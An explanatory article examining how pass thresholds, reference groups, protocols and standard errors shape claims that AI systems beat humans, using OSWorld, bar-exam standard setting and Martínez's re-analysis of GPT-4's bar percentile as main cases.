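# Arbitrary Pass Thresholds in AI Capability Claims

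## What a claim that AI passed a test is made of

People describe the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely through tests. A company announces that its model passed a professional exam, or a newspaper reports that a chatbot has reached human level. Such claims turn a measured quantity into a yes-or-no verdict, which requires a threshold. Somebody chooses that threshold, along with the test, the people used for comparison and the testing conditions, and a different reasonable choice can reverse the verdict.

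Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including conceptual physics and professional accounting. In December 2023, Google's chief executive said that a version of the company's Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, making Gemini "the first model to outperform human experts", according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*.

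### The five parts of a claim

In March 2026 OpenAI made the same kind of claim about a different skill, operating a desktop computer. Its *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model had a 75.0% success rate on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The claim consists of a score, the threshold it passed, the reference group whose results set that threshold, the test protocol, and the wording.

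The score is the number the scoring rule produces, here the share of tasks completed. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original benchmark, a set of 369 everyday tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The system under test receives a written instruction, such as filling the background of an open image with green, and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it stops, a script checks only the final state of the machine. Other scoring rules would give different numbers for the same behaviour. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder successor with 108 long tasks, reports two scores per system, one for tasks completed in full and one that gives partial credit.

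The 72.4% line comes from the 2024 paper, as OpenAI's footnote acknowledges. Student testers completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%. OpenAI's model, however, took a later version of the test. The benchmark's makers published a repaired edition in July 2025, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes more than 300 fixes, mainly to the scripts that grade the tasks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark task by task and found that the update also changed most of the instructions, and that a further tenth have changed since. The human figure stayed the same. Epoch AI assumes that some of the students' failures came from faulty tasks, a few of which the makers have since fixed. If so, the same students would do better on the repaired test, and the line is too low, though only a new round of human testing could establish by how much.

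The reference group is the people an AI is compared with. Xie and colleagues recruited college students majoring in computer science who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs. "Human performance" in OpenAI's sentence therefore means how well computer-literate people do on tasks and programs that are new to them. Someone who edits images in GIMP or builds spreadsheets in LibreOffice every day would presumably score higher, and someone who rarely uses a computer would score lower.

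The protocol is everything fixed about how a test runs: prompts, tools, time, number of attempts and grading. The harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and context, determines much of it. Small changes to the protocol can shift a score by more than the difference between two models. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.4, which was almost eight points below the human baseline. With a new setting that preserves the original resolution of the screenshots, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 74.0%, 1.6 points above the baseline. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it could take.

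The protocol also affects which skill the score measures. Epoch AI estimates that a model can do about 15% of the OSWorld tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%, so a high score may depend a good deal on programming skill.

Reports of the result also differ in their wording. The Next Web (2026) wrote that GPT-5.4 was "ahead of the reported human performance benchmark", where "reported" signals that the benchmark is someone's measurement. A vendor's blog post, Appalach AI's *GPT-5.4 Beats Humans at Desktop Work*, dropped that qualification from its title and wrongly labelled 72.4% a "human expert baseline", though the testers were new to the software. GPT-5.4 was also not the first model to beat the human score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 72.7%, as heise online's *GPT-5.4* noted, beating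 the students by about one task.

A headline writer also chooses which system represents "AI". *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter's trial of chatbots on South Korea's university entrance exam. A paid Claude model answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but missed 14 of the 46 in mathematics. "AI fails nearly a third of maths questions" would have been an equally accurate headline but given readers the opposite impression. The systems also differed in timing, settings and tools, so the trial can't be used to rank them.

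### Comparison with people and comparison with a standard

The American psychologist Robert Glaser coined the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" for two kinds of test result. A norm-referenced result compares a test-taker with other people, while a criterion-referenced result compares them with a stated standard of what they should be able to do. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner judges whether each candidate can drive safely, and a whole class of learners may pass on the same day. A contest for fifty university places is norm-referenced because the fifty-first candidate is rejected, however good they are. Professional exams with a cut score, the lowest mark that passes, are usually meant to be criterion-referenced, and exam boards often ask panels of experts where to set it.

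The usual norm-referenced figure is the percentile, the percentage of the reference group that scored below a given result. It depends on the group as well as the test-taker. A candidate who answers 80 questions correctly and outscores 900 of 1,000 people is at the 90th percentile. If the 500 lowest scorers are left out of the comparison, the same 80 answers outscore 400 of 500 people, which is the 80th percentile. GPT-4's percentile on the American bar exam fell in the same way when it was compared with a stronger group.

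A human baseline, the measured human result that an AI system must reach, is a comparison with people, though its single fixed number can make it look like a standard. GPT-5.4 outscored a group of students on OSWorld, but that doesn't show whether 75% is good enough for any particular job. Most OSWorld tasks would take a person only a few minutes, and an employer might well replace an assistant who botched one in four of them. A system that falls short of the human baseline may still be worth using if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot.

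Comparing models with people is also difficult because an exam may not measure the same thing in both. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on the January 2026 exams for entry to specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. The correlation between how hard the questions were for human candidates and how hard they were for the models was 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A simulation that treated the models as stronger human candidates gave 0.63. A human score of 95% on such an exam suggests some breadth of knowledge beyond the questions asked. The Spanish results are a reason to be more cautious about drawing that inference for a model, although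 they do not show that the models lack the knowledge.

### The precision of a score

Chance affects every benchmark score. The tasks are a sample of those that the makers could have written, and a system that does well on this sample might do slightly worse on the next. The standard error expresses the size of that effect. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system solves and *n* the number of tasks. Each task counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a quantity of that kind has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

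SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error of a 90% score on 500 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95 times in 100, a measured score lies within two standard errors of the score the system would get on an endless supply of similar questions. A measured 90% is therefore compatible with a true score from about 87% to 93%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

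Most evaluators run 361 of the OSWorld tasks and leave out eight that involve Google Drive. At 75%, the standard error on 361 tasks is 2.3 points, and the students' score has about the same. The gap between the two scores was 2.6 points, or nine to ten tasks. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points, which is larger than the gap. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because the model and the students attempted largely the same tasks, but calculating it would require task-by-task results. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors. That is about 36 tasks, several times the gap. OpenAI's word "surpassing" correctly described the two scores, but they were weak evidence that GPT-5.4 used computers better than the students did.

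Later models removed most of the doubt about whether AI systems have passed these students. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run, more than four standard errors above the students' score. The weak human baseline still makes it unclear when AI systems first passed the students.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, and they often are not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 easy prompts that come in families of four, each family built from one seed prompt. A model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail others in the same family, so the 544 prompts carry less information than 544 unrelated ones, and the formula understates the standard error. The formula also breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. For the perfect 74 out of 74 on the Korean exam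 it gives a standard error of zero, but a system with a true error rate of 4% would still get all 74 right about one time in twenty.

### Scores without a natural unit

A standard error shows how precisely a score is known, but even a precise score does not measure ability the way metres measure length. Designers choose a benchmark's tasks and usually weight them equally, so a gain of ten percentage points means only that the system solved another tenth of those tasks.

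OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design, on which the correct response is to declare the task infeasible. A system that learns to recognise them can gain up to eight points, as many as a system that masters 30 spreadsheet tasks. If OSWorld had included 60 impossible tasks, the same improvement would have raised the score by nearly twice as much. For this reason, a rise from 40 to 50 need not represent the same progress as a rise from 80 to 90. The second rise halves the failures, and it may require solving the hardest tasks in the collection, or merely lucky guesses about the intended meaning of badly written ones.

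This problem affects rankings less than it affects arithmetic on scores. If one system scores 86% and another 47% on the same test under the same protocol, the first is very probably better at that kind of task. Ratios are harder to interpret. XLANG Lab wrote in 2025 that the best system, at 60.76%, had reached "84.4% of human capability", which is its score divided by the students' 72%. The system had solved 84.4% as many tasks as the students, but nobody knows what fraction of their capability that represents. Some evaluators avoid the problem by measuring in units that exist outside the test, such as the working time a person needs to complete a task.

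### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Critics often call the thresholds in AI claims arbitrary, which can mean two things. Someone may have chosen the threshold by judgement, with reasons to put it in a certain region, though another sensible person could have put it somewhat higher or lower. The voting age is an example. Legislators had reasons for a line near adulthood, but none that distinguishes an eighteenth birthday from the day before it. Or someone may have chosen the threshold without a reason, for example by taking a round number because it was round or by borrowing a figure from a different test.

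A choice made for a reason can sound as if it had none. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark that asks which event is likely to come next, told The Markup, "It's sort of like we kind of just made these benchmarks up." But Zellers also explained that the systems of the time could answer simple questions about a Wikipedia article, and the team wanted a test that required more understanding of the world.

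Only the second meaning is a criticism in itself, and even a line without a good reason may do no harm if every reasonable alternative gives the same verdict. Which meaning applies, and whether the line misled anyone, depends on the case. In the OSWorld claim, choosing students who were new to the software was a defensible judgement for a test of general computer skill. Applying their score to a repaired version of the test was convenient but had little other justification. Readers of OpenAI's page could follow the footnote and learn that the score came from students, but readers who saw it presented as an "expert" baseline were misinformed.

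## How examiners set a pass mark

Testing bodies call choosing a cut score standard setting, and they have formal procedures for it because the result determines who may practise law or medicine. In *Setting Performance Standards*, a teaching guide for people who run exams, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) borrow a distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The performance standard is the lowest level of ability adequate for some purpose, and the passing score is the point on the test's scale that represents it. A panel of judges turns the standard into a score. Cizek and colleagues stress that the panel does not discover an existing boundary. The panel also usually lacks the authority to set the passing score, so it recommends one, which a medical board or licensing agency can adopt, adjust or reject.

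### The Angoff method

The best-known procedure goes back to a 1971 book chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff. A testing body recruits people who know the profession, and they agree on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every question, what share of borderline candidates would answer it correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. A candidate's expected number of correct answers is the sum of the probabilities of getting each question right, so the total is the score that the panel expects a borderline candidate to get. Here is an invented test with five questions:

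| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 3.50 | 2.80 | 3.45 | **3.25** |

The panel's cut score is 3.25 out of 5, so a candidate with four correct answers passes and one with three fails. Judge B alone would have set it at 2.8, and both candidates would have passed. On a 100-question test with the same pattern of estimates, the cut score would be 65 for the panel, 56 for judge B and 70 for judge A.

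Most panels now discuss their estimates and revise them in a second round. Schwartz (2025), who directs testing research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), describes how 84 lawyers, judges and legal academics did this in May 2025 for the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, a new American licensing exam for lawyers. They worked with questions from a prototype that more than 2,000 people had taken. For the written parts, each judge read real answers without seeing their marks and picked two that seemed barely good enough. If those answers had earned a 3 and a 4, the line went between those marks. On the last day the judges used the Hofstee method, in which they state the ranges of cut scores and failure rates they would find reasonable. The exam is criterion-referenced and has no set pass rate, but the judges' views on how many people should fail still served as a check.

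In the bookmark method, the organisers print the questions in order of difficulty, based on how earlier candidates did. Each judge places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below a level set by convention, often two-thirds. In the borderline-group method, teachers or supervisors name candidates they know to be near the boundary, and those candidates' median score on the test becomes the cut score.

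### Equating and errors near the line

Testing bodies write new versions, or forms, of an exam to prevent cheating, and the forms are never exactly equal in difficulty. Examiners adjust for the difference through a process called equating. Suppose the cut score on form A is 65 out of 100, and two equally able groups each take one form, averaging 70 on form A and 67 on form B with the same spread. Form B is three marks harder, so 62 on form B is equivalent to 65 on form A. Examiners can't usually assume that two groups are equally able, so they may put some of the same questions in both forms to measure the difference between the groups. A model's 70% on a set of practice questions therefore can't be called a pass or a fail until someone has converted it to the exam's scale.

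Linking two different exams takes more judgement. NCBE compared its old and new bar exams using people who had sat both, and combined the results with the panel's ratings and a model of likely pass rates. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends that states set a pass mark between 610 and 620 on the new scale, which runs from 500 to 750. That range corresponds to 260 to 270 on the old exam. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists 610 for Washington, 616 for Maryland and 620 for Illinois, while Oregon chose 615 for July 2026 and 620 for later sittings. Someone who scores 612 would therefore pass in Washington but fail in Illinois. FindLaw reports that Washington's supreme court also lowered its pass mark on the old exam by six points retroactively, so that people who had failed since 2020 could apply again if their scores now qualified.

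Any pass mark will fail some candidates who should pass and pass some who should fail, because scores vary with the choice of questions, a bad night's sleep and lucky guesses. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of three marks and the cut score is 65. A candidate whose long-run average is 68 will fail about one time in six, one whose average is 62 will pass about as often, and one whose average is 65 will pass about half the time. Under the 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, testing bodies should report the measurement error near each cut score and estimate what share of candidates would get the same result if they took the test twice.

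Raising the line lets fewer incompetent candidates through and fails more competent ones. Some statisticians have therefore looked for the line that minimises a total cost such as

α × (share wrongly failed) + β × (share wrongly passed)

where α and β are the costs of the two kinds of error. The calculation is sound, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is to license a bad doctor than to turn away a good one.

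### Glass, Popham and the charge of arbitrariness

The American education researcher Gene Glass thought that every method of setting a pass mark hid an arbitrary choice. His monograph *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), which the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published in 1978, described testing experts who required two-thirds, 70% or 90% correct depending on their temperament, without considering how hard the questions would be. On one reading test, 56% of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "firm" and 88% could pick out "girl". A pass mark of eight out of ten would be much harder to reach with questions like the first than with questions like the second.

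Angoff's procedure avoids that objection because judges look at every question, but Glass raised two others. Glass argued that the idea of minimal competence has no basis in psychology, because skill is continuous and any minimum has exceptions. For example, some secretary will type more slowly than any minimum speed an employer names and still keep the job. Glass also objected that judges who accept the idea disagree about where the minimum lies.

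To show that methods disagree, Glass relied on a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which the same eight judges set a cut score for a 180-question professional exam by two methods. In Robert Ebel's method, judges sort questions by relevance and difficulty and say what share of each category a barely passing candidate should get right. In Leo Nedelsky's, they cross out the answers that a barely passing candidate should recognise as wrong and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. Ebel's method gave a cut score of 69%, and Nedelsky's gave 46%. Glass calculated that about 7% of candidates would pass at the higher score and 63% at the lower.

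Glass estimated those pass rates by assuming that scores followed a bell curve around 90 out of 180. The 23-point gap was measured, but on only eight people and one exam. The assumption of random guessing probably accounts for some of the gap. Nedelsky expected the method to give a lenient pass mark and suggested adding about one standard deviation of the guessing score, but on 180 questions that comes to at most seven marks, or less than four of the 23 percentage points.

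James Popham, whose writing had helped to spread performance standards, replied to Glass in 1978 that a pass mark can rest on judgement without being capricious. Most testing specialists came to accept this. The philosopher Michael Scriven had also told Glass that an arbitrary standard was better than none. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn reads both men as defending cut scores on the more practical ground that they help to improve education, but doubts that this summary is entirely fair to them.

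Popham was right that people can give good reasons for a pass mark. But the judges in Andrews and Hecht's experiment worked carefully both times and still reached two different results.

*A Standard Setting Exercise* (Linacre, 1996) describes a panel that considered a paper rated 6 a surer pass than one rated 11, which made Linacre doubt the original ratings. American states have differed far more than that panel. Education Week (2016) reported that in more than half of them, the share of pupils rated "proficient" on the 2013–14 state test was 30 percentage points higher than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. When states adopted tougher standards, the share in many of them fell from the 70s and 80s to the 20s and 30s. NAEP's own pass marks are open to doubt too. An opinion article in Education Week (2011) quotes a 1999 finding by the National Academy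 of Sciences that NAEP's judges had rated different types of question inconsistently.

The new bar exam is a more favourable case, since Schwartz reports that the workshop's three methods "converged closely". That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the judges reviewed the results of the first two days before giving their Hofstee limits, so the methods were not independent. Still, the workshop improved on earlier practice. Joan Howarth, an emerita law professor, said in ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam* that earlier pass rates in many states were "a product of intuition, protectionist politics and tradition more than psychometrics". She welcomed the new work but complained that NCBE had not released the kind of report that other professions routinely publish. NCBE published a longer account, the *NextGen UBE Comprehensive Report* (2026), the following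 May.

Licensing bodies can answer Glass regardless of how well panels agree, because they must either admit a candidate or not. Glass wanted schools to give up absolute pass marks and ask only whether results were rising or falling, which doesn't help a court decide whether to admit a single applicant. People who report an AI system's exam results don't have to decide whether to admit it to the bar, so they can give its score and the previous model's score on the same exam without saying whether it passed.

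### How the line distorts a trend

Measuring change instead of level avoids the problem of choosing a pass mark only if the measure of change doesn't also depend on one. School systems usually report the percentage of pupils who are "proficient", meaning those above a cut score. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, calls trends in these percentages "pliable" because a different cut score gives a different trend.

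Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean rises from 50 to 55. Every part of the distribution moves up by five points. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, the share above a line at *c* is 1 − Φ((*c* − mean) / 10), which gives these results:

| Line | Share above, mean 50 | Share above, mean 55 | Gain in points |
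|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69% | 84% | 15 |
| 55 | 31% | 50% | 19 |
| 65 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| 75 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 |

An official who sets the pass mark at 55 can announce a gain of 19 points in the pass rate, while one who sets it at 75 can announce a gain of less than two. The second official could also say that the number of top performers had nearly quadrupled. The gain is largest when the pass mark lies between the two means, because scores are densest there and the most people cross it.

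If the spread of scores changes too, the pass rate can rise at one threshold and fall at another. For example, if the mean rises from 50 to 52 while the standard deviation shrinks from 10 to 7, the share above 50 rises from 50% to 61%, but the share above 65 falls from 6.7% to 3.2%. Ho found such reversals in real data. Between 2003 and 2005, Arizona's trend in fourth-grade reading on NAEP ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of two, depending on which of the test's three thresholds was used. *Why We Shouldn't Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement* (Eduwonkette, 2008) describes a case in New York where the average English score stayed at 661 from one year to the next while the share of proficient pupils rose from 68% to 71%.

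Ho's alternative is the probability that a randomly chosen later score is higher than a randomly chosen earlier one. A value of 50% means no overall change. In the example with a constant spread, the difference between two such scores has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so the probability is Φ(5 / 14.1), about 64%. The calculation uses no cut score, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the result. In *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, Ho (2008) applied the criticism to the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law that required states to report how many pupils reached set levels.

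The number of exams an AI model passes is also a percent-above-cut figure. A gain of three points on each of six exams adds six to that number if the model was just below every pass mark, but adds nothing if it had already passed them all.

### What a licensing cut score assumes

Under the 1999 *Standards*, a licensing cut score should depend on the knowledge and skill that acceptable work in the occupation requires, and testing bodies should not adjust it to control how many people pass. Its validity depends on whether it separates adequate from inadequate performance. Examiners judge this for a particular kind of candidate, and much of what makes a pass meaningful comes from outside the exam.

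Most American bar candidates have spent three years at law school, and the states also check their character, so the exam doesn't have to test everything a lawyer needs. Examiners also don't expect a new lawyer to work alone on everything. The panel in May 2025 pictured a "minimally qualified candidate" who knows the core legal concepts, spots significant issues and writes adequately, but may still need guidance on complex analysis and professional judgement. New doctors, similarly, continue under supervision for years. The cut score is the lowest acceptable level for someone who will have that support.

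Examiners also rely on human abilities being correlated. A law graduate who can answer hard questions about contracts can almost always do the easier, untested things. No bar exam checks whether a candidate will cite court decisions that don't exist. Examiners had little reason to expect this mistake from law graduates, but chatbots have made it in real filings. The Spanish health exams are another reason to doubt that models' abilities are correlated in the same way.

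There is little evidence that the exact pass mark matters, even for people. Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the California Cut Score*, found no relationship between a state's cut score and the number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions against its lawyers. Disciplinary records are a coarse measure because much poor legal work never reaches a regulator, but they are one of the few outcomes that anyone has compared with cut scores.

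No comparable evidence exists for software. The judges imagined a new lawyer, and bar candidates sat the prototype and wrote the just-passing papers. NCBE doesn't license software and had no reason to test whether its line separates good legal software from bad. To find out, someone would have to compare the legal work of systems that score above and below it, under the supervision that each would have in practice. The borderline-group method couldn't be used, because no one has agreed on which systems are borderline lawyers. The same lack of evidence weakens reports that a system failed a professional exam. The system may have lost marks on a format it handles badly, such as charts, and still be useful to a lawyer or doctor who checks its work.

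## What the bar exam result showed

The best-known claim that an AI system passed a professional exam dates from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. Passing means reaching a cut score, while a percentile ranks the model against other test takers, so one claim could be right and the other wrong. Later work supported the claim that GPT-4 passed but undermined the percentile claim.

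### The exam and the score

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essay questions, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, the candidate gets a file of documents and legal sources and writes, for example, a memo for a supervising lawyer. States generally set no minimum for any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

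OpenAI left the test to two law professors and two people from Casetext, a legal AI company. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024; draft released March 2023) describes how they ran it. They gave GPT-4 an official multiple-choice practice exam several times with different prompts and settings. It answered 75.7% of the questions correctly on average, against a human average of 68%, which came to 157 of the 200 points. For the written half, they gave the model the July 2022 questions one sub-question at a time. A law professor and a licensed attorney from the team graded the answers together and gave an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. That is 70%, or 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance-test points, for a total of 157 + 84 + 56 = 297. OpenAI published 298, with one more point for multiple choice.

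Each state sets its own cut score. Katz and colleagues listed a range from 260, in Alabama and Minnesota, to 273, in Arizona. An older list, UWorld's *UBE Scores by State*, puts Colorado at 276 and Alaska at 280. Several states have since lowered their scores. According to NCBE, Colorado moved to 270 with the February 2023 exam and Oklahoma to 260 in July 2024. Oklahoma's justices had originally adopted 264 by six votes to three. In an opinion that answered the dissenters, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2024) pointed to the scores of neighbouring states, which ran from 260 to 270. NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores* now lists no state above 270. GPT-4's 297 would have passed in every state on all of these lists.

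### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI cited sources for its percentiles on other exams, such as the SAT, but not for the bar. Its methods appendix mentions only that collaborators at Casetext and at CodeX, a Stanford law centre, ran the bar exam. When a Live Science reporter asked OpenAI about the bar percentile for the 2024 article *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to that appendix.

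In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified a likely source of the percentile claim in a footnote to the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues. They had used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" to place GPT-4's score close to the 90th percentile and ChatGPT's below the 10th.

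NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, so test-preparation companies refer candidates to charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam before adopting the uniform one in July 2019. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles* calls the Illinois chart the closest available gauge but stresses that it is approximate. Illinois published separate charts for its February and July sittings, and Katz and colleagues used the one for February 2019. That chart places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile and 290 at the 85th. GPT-4's score of 298 was slightly outside the top 10% even on the chart that gave it the highest percentile.

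Many people who fail in July try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of Illinois's 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters also do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. Examiners equate the sittings, so a given score reflects about the same ability in either month, but it ranks higher in February. MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor's blog post, reports that a multiple-choice score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports that the Illinois pass rate was still low in February 2026, at 41%.

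### Martínez's recalculation

Martínez placed the same scores in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come directly from the Illinois chart. July candidates include repeaters, who make up about 23% of the total nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, but no chart covers them, so he assumed their scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation.

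NCBE had published the first-timers' mean multiple-choice score, 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean, so Martínez doubled the figure to get 287.6 for the whole exam. The standard deviation σ took more work. If *x* is a state's pass mark, μ the mean, and *z* the point on the standard normal curve below which the failing share of candidates lies, then

σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

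Martínez based his estimate on New York's pass mark and first-timer pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which lets us check them. GPT-4's score of 298 is (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.30, standard deviations above the mean of 287.6, and 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with new lawyers, Martínez removed the first-time test takers who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, which was about 31% of them. Another 31% scored between 270 and GPT-4's 298, and they make up 31/69, or 45%, of those who passed. Martínez's text and main table therefore put GPT-4 at the 45th percentile, but his abstract puts it at the 48th. Another of his tables gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so he probably rounded GPT-4's score up.

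These estimates combine a national mean with one state's pass rate, and scores are only roughly normal. Neither problem changes the 62nd percentile much, because GPT-4 scored so close to the mean. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 at the 60th. The comparison with lawyers is less stable, because the pass mark determines who is included. The same method puts GPT-4 at about the 51st percentile of those who would pass at Alabama's 260 and the 42nd at Arizona's 273, so whether it beat the typical new lawyer depended on the state.

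Martínez's least reliable number is the 15th percentile on the written half. To get it, he removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed the bar. He concedes that this is implausible, since some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers, but argues that the errors on the two halves cancel out. They would not cancel for the written half alone. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, the figure would be nearer the 20th percentile, which is still low.

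The right comparison group depends on the question. First-timers are the natural group for judging how GPT-4 does against law graduates, and those who passed are the one for judging how it does against new lawyers. It is hard to think of a question that calls for a comparison with February's candidates alone. Even a well-chosen percentile is of limited use on this exam, because candidates have little reason to score above the pass mark. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares candidates to recruits who must run a seven-minute mile and so don't train to run a faster one.

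### The score itself

Martínez also checked GPT-4's 298-point score by repeating the multiple-choice test 50 times with the original two prompts. GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the published 75.7%. He then tried two new prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. On the exam's scale, the two new results are about 150 and 164 points, or the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. Changing the prompt changed the percentile more than switching the comparison group from February's candidates to first-timers did.

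He compared the grading of the written answers with the official procedure, but did not regrade the answers. States train their graders and give them detailed notes on each question. Before they start, the graders blind-mark a common set of 30 essays to make sure they give similar work the same mark. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates in Maryland. The state does not say what marks those answers earned. The two graders also knew they were reading a model's work, although they later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave them the same marks or higher.

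The conversion into points is also questionable, because states rescale written marks to match the distribution of multiple-choice scores, whereas 84 and 56 are plain percentages of the points available. Rescaling could have raised or lowered GPT-4's score, depending on how human candidates did on the same questions. A small error would matter for the percentile, since Martínez estimates that scoring nine points lower on the written half would have dropped GPT-4 from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half.

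Katz and Bommarito rejected his conclusion and, in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), defended the 90th percentile as conservative. They said they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason explains why February's candidates were the right comparison. The abstract of their final paper gives the 297 points but no percentile.

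None of this overturns the pass. With 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 113 from the written half to reach 270, an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6. The marks would have to be too generous by 0.8 on average for it to fall short. Even with the worst cases combined, 150 points with the bare prompt and nine points off the written half, its total would be 281, one more than Alaska's old pass mark. Martínez himself wrote that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass.

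The improvement over the previous model was also still very large. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, compared with the 62nd for GPT-4. One weakness is that OpenAI itself checked whether the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, and, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects, outsiders cannot verify the result.

### The 60% line in medicine

A month before GPT-4's release, Tiffany Kung and colleagues made a similar claim about the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a three-step exam for doctors. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), they reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark, which they put at about 60% correct.

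The exam has no fixed passing percentage. Its governing committee sets a pass mark on a three-digit scale and reviews it every few years. Because of equating, the share of correct answers needed to pass varies slightly from form to form. "About 60%" is a rule of thumb for candidates and is too rough to tell whether a result "near" the line is a pass, particularly since Kung and colleagues used sample questions.

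Their treatment of unclear answers mattered more than the exact line. On open-ended versions of the first step's questions, ChatGPT scored about 75% if they left out replies their graders called indeterminate and about 45% if they counted those replies as wrong, so the same answers could fall well above or well below 60%. GPT-4 soon made the argument moot by exceeding the exam's pass mark in a 2023 study by Nori and colleagues, cited in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics*.

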